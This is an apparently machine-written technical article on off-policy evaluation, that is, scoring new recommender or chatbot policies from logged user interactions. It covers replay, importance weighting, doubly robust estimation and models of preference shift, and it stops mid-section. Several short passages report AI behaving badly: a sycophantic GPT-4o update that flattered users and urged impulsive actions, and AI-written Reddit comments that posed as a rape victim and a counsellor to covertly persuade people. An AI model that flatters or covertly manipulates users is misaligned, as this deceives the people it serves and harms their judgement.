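# Off-policy evaluation on logged user interactions as a substitute for new human trials

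## What an interaction log records and what is asked of it

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a new decision rule would perform from records of how people responded to an older one. Companies that run news feeds, online shops, advertising systems and chatbots use it because they revise these systems constantly and cannot try every revision on their customers. They ordinarily use it to sort promising revisions from poor ones before a proper test. A more ambitious use would replace the test with the records, so that no new people would have to use the revised system. Whether this is possible depends on what the records contain and what one wants to know.

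### One entry in the log

When someone visits a news site, the site has some information about them, such as their location and past reading. It picks an article to show at the top of the page and then detects whether they click on it. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service that makes such choices for websites and saves each one as a row of four fields, (x, a, r, p).

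The context, x, is what the system knows about the user and the situation when it chooses an action. The action, a, is what the system then shows or says, which may be an item, a list of items or a chatbot's reply. The reward, r, is the recorded response that someone has chosen to score. On a news site, it is usually 1 for a click and 0 for no click, but a rating or the minutes spent watching could also be used. A reward in this sense does not imply that the user benefited.

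The last field, p, is the propensity, the probability with which the system chose the action it took. If the system had a 30 per cent chance of showing an opinion piece, and showed it, p is 0.3. Many systems leave part of the choice to chance instead of always showing the item predicted to do best, because if a site never shows sports articles to some group of readers, its operators never find out whether those readers would have clicked on them.

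*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released about 26 million rows of real data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. Each row records the shopper's age, gender and past clicks in scrambled form, the garment's price, brand and category, its position on the page, whether the shopper clicked, and the probability that the system would display that garment in that position. The researchers computed these probabilities by simulation, which required the settings of the algorithm that had been running.

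Rows like these can be less reliable than they look. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news portal, would override the algorithm by locking a breaking story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only the editors' choice. Rewards also arrive seconds to days after the action, so a program that learns from the early ones will temporarily favour whatever people click on quickly, including clickbait.

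Even a row recorded without error holds only the visitor's response to the article she was shown, not how she would have responded to the others. Li, Chu and colleagues (2011), who worked with logs from Yahoo's front page, call such data "partial-label" in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. By contrast, when a program is trained to recognise dogs in photographs, the label "dog" is enough to determine whether any guess is right or wrong.

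*KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) supplies nearly all the responses that an ordinary log lacks for a chosen set of users and videos. The researchers selected 1,411 users of the short-video app Kuaishou and 3,327 videos, many of which those users had already watched. They then altered the app's recommendation rule for 15 days to push the remaining videos into the same users' feeds. The resulting table covers 99.6 per cent of all user-video pairs; the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain authors. A larger table from the same app, without the forced exposure, covers 16.3 per cent, which is still high compared with the 1 per cent covered by a well-known Yahoo collection of ratings on randomly chosen items. Even the fuller table records each user's response to a video only after the particular videos she had seen before it, so it doesn't show how she would have responded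 a week earlier or after watching different videos.

### Policies, values and an invented news feed

A policy is a rule that gives, for each context, the probability of each action the system may take. The usual notation is π(a | x). The logging policy is the one that was running while the log accumulated, and the target policy is the new one whose merits are in question. The value of a policy is the average reward it earns per decision. In the formulation of Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, the average runs over the contexts that turn up, the actions that the policy draws and the responses of the users, so that

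V(π) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(a, x),

where μ(a, x) is the mean reward of action a in context x. When the reward is a click, μ is just the click rate. Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of V for the target policy from data recorded under the logging policy.

The example from here on is an invented news feed that shows each visitor one of three items. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat every visit as the same context.

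| Item | Click rate | Logging policy | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Opinion piece | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sensational story | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The value of the logging policy is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.116, or about 116 clicks in a thousand visits. (Real rates can be far lower. In the ZOZOTOWN campaign that covered all items, shoppers clicked on 0.50 per cent of displays under the retailer's algorithm and on 0.35 per cent when the choice was purely random.)

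The value of the target policy would be easy to compute from the click rates, but the operator of the feed doesn't know them and has to estimate the value from a log. Out of every thousand rows, roughly 600 concern the calm report, 300 the opinion piece and 100 the sensational story, so the log has the least data on the item that the target policy would show most. Several estimators work with such logs, and they differ in how they handle this imbalance.

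The log contains some responses to each of the three items. The logging policy's support in a given context is the set of actions it takes with more than zero probability, which here is the whole menu. A fourth item that the feed had never shown would be outside the support, and the log would contain no responses to it.

### Why not simply run the new policy?

The direct way to learn the target policy's value is to use it. In a live test, or A/B test, a service randomly assigns some of its current users to the new policy and others to the old one, then compares the results. "New human trial" is a broader term for any experiment that exposes people to the target policy and measures the effect, whether those people are customers using the service as usual or volunteers whom researchers have recruited and paid.

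Live tests take engineering work, user traffic and time. Li and colleagues mention the engineering needed to put an untried method into a working product, and the difficulty of repeating a comparison when a site's figures vary so much over time. A live test of a policy uses only the data that policy has generated, so a company with fifty candidates has to split its traffic roughly fifty ways. Douglas and colleagues point out that long experiments delay improvements and keep some users on poor recommendations in the meantime. A trial of how two months of use affects people takes at least two months. The EU AI Act gives developers a further reason to hesitate, because the exemption for pre-release research in *Article 2* does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

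A new trial can also put its participants at risk, which matters most when the policy may be manipulating them. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had spent months posting AI-written comments there to see whether they changed minds. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and the forum's members had not consented. The principal investigator received a formal warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would stay unpublished and that Reddit's chief lawyer was considering legal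 action. The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's approach, which was to test its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum.

The complaint in that case was mainly about deception and missing consent. A trial with informed volunteers would avoid both, but it would still expose people to the possible harm. If the operator of the invented feed fears that showing readers 60 per cent sensational stories is bad for them, a live test would require showing some readers that mix.

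### What a policy earns and what it does to people

A trial can measure two things that are easy to confuse: how much reward the policy earns, and whether and how it changes the beliefs, moods, habits or wants of the people who interact with it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study policy-induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users want that the recommender's policy causes. They argue that choosing a recommender also means choosing a way of influencing its users, and that standard engagement metrics assign no value, good or bad, to that influence. A system could completely replace a user's tastes and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged.

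Suppose the hypothetical feed adopts the target policy and clicks go up. Readers may have always preferred sensational stories and the old policy showed them too few, or they may have developed the preference after a month of seeing such stories. Total clicks could be the same in either case. The definition of value doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it averages over contexts drawn from a fixed distribution. In the setting that Douglas and colleagues use, what the feed shows today doesn't affect who visits tomorrow or what frame of mind they are in.

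A trial can separate a feed's effect on engagement from its effect on users' views if it measures both. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also shifted their views on policy and current political news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with no detectable effect on their party allegiance. X could have obtained something like the engagement figure from its own logs, but measuring the change in views required a questionnaire.

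Even a trial may not show how a system affects people. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, after a small live test in which users seemed to like it. The update was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the live test lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Such tests tracked thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, which are closer to reward signals than to measures of the effect on people.

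### Three views of what a log can replace

Some researchers hold that logs are enough, provided that the logging policy randomised its choices with known probabilities. Such a log is already an experiment, and an analyst can use it to score any number of policies that nobody has run. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) argued that recorded random traffic allows a reliable evaluation of any bandit algorithm, a program that learns which action to take from the rewards of its earlier actions. Their study of Yahoo's logs as a substitute for live tests followed a year later.

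Others would add a model of how users change. Carroll and colleagues train one on histories of what users saw and chose, then simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a recommender they have not used. On this view, past behaviour contains information about how people respond to influence, and the model uses it to predict their responses to a new policy before anyone is exposed to it.

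The remaining view is that answering questions about influence on people requires new human data, however good the log is. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a recent trial of the kind supporters of this view have in mind, with 3,160 participants. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against some participants' opinion on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, and their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36. Supporters of new trials would doubt that anyone could have worked out either number from old conversation logs.

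## The case for logs alone

A drug trial assigns patients to treatment A or B at random, so if more people recover on A, the reason cannot be that healthier people chose it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) points out that the same results can be used, without treating more patients, to estimate the recovery rate if the two treatments were given in proportions no doctor has tried. If 60 per cent of patients recovered on A and 40 per cent on B, a hospital that gave A to three quarters of similar patients and B to the rest should expect about 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 per cent to recover.

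People who think a log can replace a trial apply the same reasoning to websites that make some of their choices at random. A new policy mixes the same actions in different proportions, which depend on the context. The two main ways to estimate its reward are to discard logged rows until the rest match those proportions, or to keep every row and change how much each one counts.

### Replay

The discarding method is called replay, and Li and colleagues worked out its properties for Yahoo's front page. It needs a log from a period in which the site chose uniformly at random among its K articles, so that every article had a propensity of 1/K. The analyst goes through the rows in order:

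1. Read the context of the next row and find out which article the target policy would show.
2. If the log has the same article, keep the row and add its reward to a running total. A target policy that learns as it goes may now learn from this row.
3. If the log has a different article, skip the row and carry on as though the visit had never happened.
4. At the end, divide the total reward by the number of rows kept.

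Discarding the rows that don't match causes no bias here, although discarding data that doesn't fit usually does. The article was drawn at random, regardless of who the visitor was or what the target policy would have chosen, so every row has the same 1/K chance of a match. The visitors in the kept rows are therefore a random sample of all visitors, and each of them saw the article that the target policy would have shown.

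Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of T kept rows is exactly as likely under replay as in a live run of T visits. The proof works row by row, showing that if the sequences have the same distribution up to some row, they still do after the next one. Given the same history, a policy treats the next visitor the same way in both settings. That visitor comes from the same population in both, because a match is equally likely for every context, and her click or lack of one is a real response to the article the policy chose. The theorem covers policies that learn from each reward as well as fixed rules.

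Replay needs a lot of data. If one row in K matches, it takes KT rows on average to obtain T matches. The number needed is rarely much higher, since 2K(T + ln(1/δ)) rows are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. Yahoo had about 20 articles available at any moment, so for any one policy, replay would keep about 2 million of the 40 million rows that the researchers collected over ten days in 2009.

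For a fixed policy and K articles, a log of L rows yields about L/K matches. If the policy's true click rate is g, each match is a yes-or-no outcome with variance g(1 − g), which is at most g. The average over the matches therefore has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of at most about √(Kg/L). This limit halves if the log is four times as long and doubles if there are four times as many articles. Li and colleagues prove a bound of this order, with an extra logarithmic term for the level of confidence, and their click rates from replay came very close to those from live traffic.

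For programs that learn, the theorem guarantees only that replay is right on average over many runs, and a single run can be far off. Li and colleagues give the example of two articles, one that everybody clicks on and one that nobody does, and a program that permanently chooses one of them based on a feature of the first visitor that is as random as a coin toss. Its expected click rate is 0.5, but every run gives either 0 or 1, however long the log. Results varied much less when they ran three common programs 100 times each on random halves of a day's data, with a standard deviation of at most about 2.4 per cent of the average.

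Learning programs also get fewer chances to learn under replay. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (Nicol, Mary and Preux, 2014) calls this problem "time acceleration". With 20 articles, a program learns from one visit where a live run would have given it twenty. News stories last between a few hours and two days, so the program has to find the good ones before they expire, and a longer log doesn't help because its extra rows concern other stories. A crude program that learns fast can then beat a better one that learns slowly, and Nicol, Mary and Preux think this probably decided a public contest on Yahoo data. They propose drawing rows from the log at random, with repeats, until there are K times as many, where K is the number of articles. They then run replay on the enlarged log and average the results over many such logs. They also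 add a little noise to the contexts so that the program doesn't memorise the repeated rows.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It uses replay only to compare the shapes of learning curves and rank them, not to estimate absolute performance. It scores fixed policies with the doubly robust estimator explained below.

Matching on its own also goes wrong if the log is not uniform. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) ran replay on a randomised advertising trial in which 85 per cent of people had received the treatment. One learning program proposed treatment for 53 per cent of people, yet 85 per cent of the rows that survived matching were treatments. Similarly, out of 10,000 rows from the invented news feed, matching would keep about 1,200 with the calm report, 600 with the opinion piece and 600 with the sensational story, even though the target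 policy would show the sensational story most. The click rate among the kept rows is 0.130, while the target policy's value is 0.164.

A second random draw can correct the proportions. If the analyst keeps all 1,000 rows with the sensational story, one in nine of those with the opinion piece and one in eighteen of those with the calm report, about 1,667 rows remain, in the target policy's proportions. But this discards five sixths of the log. The analyst could instead keep every row and give less weight to those with the opinion piece or the calm report.

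### Weighting every row

The importance weight of a row is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the action's propensity. If π is the target policy and π₀ the logging policy, the weight is

w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

In the feed, the weights are 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for the calm report, 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 for the opinion piece and 0.6/0.1 = 6 for the sensational story. The target policy would show the sensational story six times as often as the logging policy did, so each response to it counts six times. The inverse propensity scoring estimator, or IPS, is the average of the weighted rewards over the n rows of the log:

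V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

IPS is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs equals the true value. The proof takes three lines:

E[w r] = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × μ(a, x)

= Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(a, x)

= V(π).

The top line averages over interactions under the logging policy, where context x occurs with probability Pr(x), the policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a | x), and the mean reward is μ(a, x). The logging policy's probabilities cancel, leaving the definition of the target policy's value. The proof holds for a log of any size and requires no theory of why people click, but it depends on four assumptions.

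The cancellation is valid only if π₀(a | x) is not zero. The logging policy must therefore have some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take, a condition known as full support. The sum would omit clicks on any action that the logging policy never takes.

The propensities must also be correct. If the sensational story had a propensity of 0.1 but the log records 0.2, its weight falls from 6 to 3 and the estimate from 0.164 to 0.104. An operator who controls the random draw can record the exact propensity. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues explain in *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) that Netflix reserves a small fraction of its traffic for a policy that picks artwork and video previews at random from a known distribution. In their experience, logging these probabilities exactly is "the single most important ingredient" for offline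 scores that track live results.

This is harder for other services. Many randomise by Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses each action with the probability that it is best, given the data so far. These probabilities are hard to compute, so the researchers who released the ZOZOTOWN log had to simulate them. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (2025) derives exact formulas for several common versions. According to Malmir, Radwan and colleagues in *Beyond IPS* (2026), propensities are often unavailable at Meta, where several programs in a row narrow down the advertisements that a user might see. They instead predict the rewards with a model, and propose a rule for when to trust the result and when to send the candidates to a live test.

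The proof also uses the same μ(a, x) for both policies, which would be wrong if something outside the recorded context affected both the choice of action and the response. For example, MSN's editors lock a breaking story in place when readers are unusually keen on news, so the story's logged click rate partly reflects that interest. Randomisation prevents this problem because, if the choice depends only on the recorded context and a random draw, it cannot share an unrecorded cause with the response, even one nobody has thought of. Ordinary logs without randomisation do not have this protection.

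Finally, Pr(x) stays the same, so the policy must not affect which people turn up or what state they are in. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, contrast this with medicine, where a treatment usually changes the patient's condition at the next visit. They also assume that responses to a given action in a given context don't change over time. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that estimators that treat contexts as independent of earlier actions measure only how well a policy earns immediate rewards. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* applies the same restriction when it asks how a system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions".

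An operator can ensure full support, correct propensities and no hidden common causes by randomising properly and recording the draw, but whether contexts are independent depends on how users behave.

Replay on a uniform log is a special case of weighting. If the target policy always shows the same article in a given context, the weight is 1/(1/K) = K when the logged article matches and 0 when it does not. IPS therefore adds up the rewards of the matching rows and divides by L/K, the expected number of matches, while replay divides by the actual number. Even here, the large weights have a drawback, because they turn rewards between 0 and 1 into rewards between 0 and K (*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, 2025).

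### The news feed on 10,000 rows

Suppose the feed's operator has a log of 10,000 visits in which every item appeared and was clicked exactly as often as its probabilities imply.

| Item | Rows | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report | 6,000 | 600 | 1/3 | 200 |
| Opinion piece | 3,000 | 360 | 2/3 | 240 |
| Sensational story | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,160 | | 1,640 |

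The estimate is 1,640/10,000 = 0.164, which is the target policy's true value. A real log would miss by some amount, because chance affects both which items appear and who clicks. The variance of one weighted reward shows how large the miss is likely to be. A click is either 0 or 1, so r² = r, and

E[w²r] = 0.6 × (1/9) × 0.10 + 0.3 × (4/9) × 0.12 + 0.1 × 36 × 0.20 ≈ 0.743.

Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.164² ≈ 0.027, gives a variance of 0.716. The standard error over 10,000 rows is √(0.716/10,000) ≈ 0.0085. In a live run of the target policy, every visit would have a weight of 1, so the variance would be 0.164 × 0.836 ≈ 0.137 and the standard error over 10,000 visits would be about 0.0037. The log therefore gives about the same precision as 1,900 live visits. Nearly all of the variance comes from the sensational story, because the estimate relies on 200 clicks that each count six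 times.

Even so, the result is good enough to act on. An approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.147 to 0.181, well above the logging policy's 0.116. The operator can conclude that the target policy would attract more clicks, and no reader has had to see a feed with 60 per cent sensational stories. If the logging policy had shown the sensational story with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weight would be 60 and the standard error about 0.027, too large for a confident decision.

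The same 10,000 rows can score any other policy that chooses among the three items, so the candidates don't have to split the data as they would in a live test. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes a large-scale use of this approach on the Bing search engine. An advertisement on Bing had to reach a minimum score before it could appear in the prominent positions on the page. For five weeks, the researchers multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, on every page in their sample, and they logged 22 million pages.

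They used this log to estimate the number of advertisements, the clicks and the revenue under a range of other minimums. They could also use the same rows to study minimums that vary with the search query, or how much randomisation Bing could afford in future. The estimates agreed closely with measurements from a separate group of pages where the minimum was actually about 18 per cent lower. The randomisation slightly raised the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates became much less certain for minimums outside the range covered by the random multiplier.

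### Reducing the effect of large weights

The simplest way to deal with large weights is to clip them, either by capping them at a limit or by dropping the rows whose weights exceed it. Clipping reduces the variance but introduces bias. In the feed, a limit of 3 would cut the standard error to 0.0044, close to that of a live run, but it would also lower the estimate to 0.104. The operator would then wrongly conclude that the target policy earns less than the current one.

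*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* addresses this danger by reporting how large the bias could be. Suppose the analyst drops every row with a weight above 5, including the sensational story. The remaining rows contribute 0.044 to the estimate, and their weights average 0.4 over the whole log. The target policy must therefore choose the dropped actions in the other 60% of its decisions. The click rate for those actions could be anything from 0 to 1, so the policy's value lies between 0.044 and 0.644.

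That range is useless for a decision, but the analyst can use it to diagnose the problem. The logging policy should take the neglected actions more often if this range is wide, and the log should be longer if the margin of ordinary sampling error is wide. In practice, the researchers obtained consistent results with the limit set at the fifth largest weight in the data, which removes very few rows from a log of millions.

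Knowing how a system works can also make the weights smaller. Bing's users see the page but not the scores that determine which advertisements appear on it, and many scores lead to the same page. The researchers could therefore compare how probable the page was under the two policies, rather than how probable the scores were. This let them make accurate estimates for a much wider range of minimums with the same data.

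Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The weights average 1 over many logs, but in any one log they may not. Suppose that, by chance, the sensational story appeared 1,060 times instead of 1,000 and the calm report only 5,940 times, with the usual click rates. Plain IPS gives 0.171, which is too high because the extra appearances of the popular story inflate the estimate. Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights, now 10,340, and gives 0.165. Self-normalised estimates also stay within the range of the rewards, whereas plain IPS can produce a click rate above 1.

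In return, the estimator is only asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its bias disappears as the log grows (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024, *Δ-OPE*). It can also hide a lack of support. If the target policy would choose an item missing from the log half the time, the weights will average about 0.5 instead of 1, which should alert the analyst. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this warning, and *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* rejects self-normalisation for this reason.

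*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) uses the self-normalised estimate to calculate a lower bound that a policy's true value very probably exceeds. When an operator has scored fifty candidates, the highest noisy estimate is often high only by chance. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound guards against that.

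### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can avoid weights altogether by fitting a model, μ̂(a, x), that predicts the reward of each action in each context. The direct method averages these predictions over the actions that the target policy would take. Its variance is low, but any error in the model goes into the answer, and a model trained on the log will have learned most about the actions that the logging policy preferred. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weights only to correct them:

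V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) μ̂(a, xᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − μ̂(aᵢ, xᵢ)) ].

The inner sum is the direct method's prediction for row i. The last term is the difference between the real and predicted rewards, weighted as in IPS. If the propensities are right, this term corrects the model's errors on average, even when the model is bad. Wrong weights don't bias the estimate if the model is right, because the differences then average zero.

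In the feed example, suppose a poor model predicts a click rate of 0.10 for every item. The direct method then gives 0.10, while the doubly robust estimator, with correct propensities, adds a correction of 0.064 to get 0.164. Now suppose the model is perfect but the log records the sensational story's propensity as 0.2, twice its true value. IPS then gives 0.104, while the doubly robust estimator still gives 0.164.

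If the model and the propensity are both wrong in these ways, the doubly robust estimate is 0.134, which is 0.030 too low. The error is 0.060 for IPS and 0.064 for the direct method. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the errors in the model and the propensity. Here the model is wrong about the sensational story by 0.10, the true propensity is half the recorded one, and the target policy shows the story with probability 0.6, so the bias is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.030. Their proof requires fitting the model and computing the estimate on different rows, for instance by splitting the log in two.

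One test of the doubly robust estimator used nine public datasets in which every example has a known correct category. A simulated logging policy guessed a category at random and recorded only whether the guess was right, so the log was incomplete, as real logs are, but the correct answers were still available for checking. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had a large bias on these data. IPS and the doubly robust estimator had essentially none, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than IPS.

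For the invented feed, the methods compare as follows. All the figures assume correct propensities.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Live run of 10,000 visits | 0.164 | 0.0037 |
| Replay with a second random draw | 0.164 | 0.0091 |
| IPS | 0.164 | 0.0085 |
| IPS with weights limited to 3 | 0.104 | 0.0044 |
| Self-normalised | 0.164 | 0.0078 |
| Doubly robust with a perfect model | 0.164 | 0.0077 |

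Even with a perfect model of the readers, doubly robust estimation reduces the standard error by only about a tenth. The model removes the noise from which items happened to appear, but it can't predict whether a particular person will click, and that randomness is still multiplied by a weight of 6. Doubly robust estimation helps more where the context and action largely determine the reward.

Fitting a reward model can also make estimates worse. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) examines logs from policies that were still learning, so the propensities changed over time. On these logs, a simple weighted estimator consistently performed about as well as more complex doubly robust ones, and it was sometimes more stable, because a reward model trained on shifting data can be unreliable.

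### Recent refinements

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 tries to get more precision out of the same rows. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation as two forms of one idea, a baseline correction. The simplest version subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

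V̂(π) = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

This estimator is unbiased for any β chosen in advance, and the thesis gives a formula for the β with the lowest variance. For the feed, that β is about 0.207 and gives a standard error of 0.0077, the same to four decimal places as with a perfect model of the readers.

*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator that combines the bounded estimates of self-normalisation with the simpler linear form of plain IPS. It outperformed strong alternatives in experiments, particularly when the analyst had the wrong model of the logging policy. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) observes that doubly robust estimation reduces variance mainly by predicting rewards, and proposes an estimator that addresses the variance from the weights themselves.

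Instead of choosing among estimators, an analyst can combine them. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, borrows a technique that medical researchers use to pool the results of several studies. It takes a weighted average of the estimates, with the weights adding up to 1 and chosen to make the variance as small as possible. The calculation must allow for the fact that all the estimates come from the same log and so tend to be wrong together. If V̂ is the list of estimates, Σ is the table of their variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones, the combined estimate is

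(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹V̂) / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**).

Jeunen tried combining estimators on the ZOZOTOWN data, using the log of purely random choices to predict how the retailer's own algorithm would do in the men's campaign. The combined confidence interval was 47 per cent as wide as that of the best single estimator, and it contained the true value. Narrowing the interval that much without combining estimators would take about four times as much data. The improvement was smaller in the other campaigns, where the individual estimators already did well.

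The combined estimate is less reliable when one of its inputs is precise but wrong, because it gives most weight to whichever input appears most precise. In Jeunen's simulations, once the log reached about a million rows, the direct method's estimate appeared very precise but was slightly wrong, which made the combined estimate less accurate.

### When a log beats a live test

An operator who is choosing between two policies needs to know the difference between them more than the value of either. Jeunen and Ustimenko estimate the difference directly from a single log, by averaging

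[(π(a | x) − π′(a | x)) / π₀(a | x)] × r,

where π′ is the policy now in use. The same rows serve for both policies, so a run of unusually eager readers raises both estimates, and much of the luck cancels out. In a live test the policies serve different people, and each group brings its own luck.

This can make a log more precise than the live test it replaces. Suppose the feed's operator considers a milder change, to proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which would raise the click rate from 0.116 to 0.126. A live test with 10,000 visits for each policy estimates this difference of 0.010 with a standard error of about 0.0046. The existing log of 10,000 rows estimates it with a standard error of about 0.0015. For the original target policy, in which 60 per cent of stories are sensational, the live test is more precise, with a standard error of 0.0049 against 0.0073 for the log.

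Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found the same pattern in simulations based on KuaiRec, the nearly complete table of users' responses to videos. They ran 10,000 simulated comparisons between two fairly similar recommendation policies. The live test chose the worse policy in 27.49 per cent of them, while IPS, using data from only one of the two policies, did so in 9.05 per cent. IPS estimated each policy's value less precisely than the live test did, but its errors for the two policies tended to go in the same direction. The advantage disappeared when the policies differed too much, because the weights became very large.

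The simulation favours the log in one respect. It draws each user's response from a fixed table, so earlier recommendations cannot affect later responses, and the assumption that contexts don't depend on the policy holds automatically. Within that setting, the result shows that a log is useful for more than choosing which policies deserve a live test, contrary to the common view. Most changes companies make to their recommenders are small, and the log did best on small changes.

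Konishi and colleagues also apply the weighting to the live test. They define a hypothetical third policy between the two being tested, use each group's data to compare that group's policy with it, and add the two differences. The best intermediate policy chooses each action in proportion to 2π_Aπ_B/(π_A + π_B), where π_A and π_B are the action's probabilities under the two real policies. Its weights cannot become very large, even when the real policies have little in common. In one set of simulations, this method needed 100 to 200 samples to reduce the rate of wrong choices to 5 per cent, while the ordinary analysis needed 350 to 400.

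## The case for logs plus a model of how users change

The estimators described so far work only if what the feed shows visitors today doesn't affect the state they arrive in tomorrow. Researchers who would add a model of how users change accept that this condition is false, but they think a log can still often replace a trial because it records how people change as well as what they click.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes systems built at Adobe on the premise that a recommendation can affect how a user responds to all later ones. The paper measures clicks per visitor instead of clicks per visit, and its example is a car maker's website. One policy offers every visitor a discount at once, and people either take it or leave for good. Another leads up to the discount with a finance offer and a service deal. Suppose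 that 100 people make one visit each under the first policy and click 10 times in total, while under the second they make four visits each and click 20 times in total. The second policy gets twice as many clicks per visitor (0.2 against 0.1) but half as many per visit (5 per cent against 10). Anyone who scored the logged visits separately would choose the wrong policy, because the policy affects how many visits people make.

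The invented news feed shows how a log can contain evidence about how a feed influences its readers. Suppose the log links each reader's visits together and every reader visits six times. Since the feed chooses stories at random, 59 per cent of readers see no sensational story in their first five visits, and just under 1 per cent see three or more. If the second group is more likely than the first to click on a sensational story at the sixth visit, the earlier stories must have caused the difference, because readers saw them at random.

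An analyst could use this evidence by weighting whole histories. The weight of a history is the product of the weights of its separate choices. The estimate is unbiased even if readers change, since each history contains the responses of someone who went through that sequence. But the log has few of the histories that would be common under the target policy, which would show three or more sensational stories in five visits to 68 per cent of readers. A history of five sensational stories in a row occurs once in 100,000 under the logging policy and has a weight of 6⁵, or 7,776. A model can get more out of the same log by also learning from similar histories, but this requires assumptions about how people change.

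### Inferring what people want from what they choose

Earlier simulations of how recommenders affect users relied on hand-written rules of human behaviour. Carroll and colleagues learn the rules from a log of the lists a recommender offered and the item the user chose from each. They train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences, as a probability distribution, from her lists and choices so far. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the network learns from her choices instead. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts the estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next list, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

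The choice model has to come from outside the log. In the form that they use, the probability that a user with preferences u picks an item of type x is proportional to

(share of x in the list) × exp(β x·u),

where x·u measures how well the item suits her and β sets how consistently she picks what suits her.

The formula is needed to distinguish a change in a reader's taste from a change in the stories she is offered. Suppose half the stories in a version of the news feed are sensational and half are calm, and a reader picks a sensational one 73 per cent of the time. Under the formula, her preference for sensational stories is 1 unit. The feed then makes nine stories in ten sensational. If her taste stays the same, she will pick a sensational story 96 per cent of the time, and an analyst who looked only at her choices might think that the feed had changed her taste. If she instead picks one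 99 per cent of the time, her preference under the formula is 2.4 units, so her taste has changed as well.

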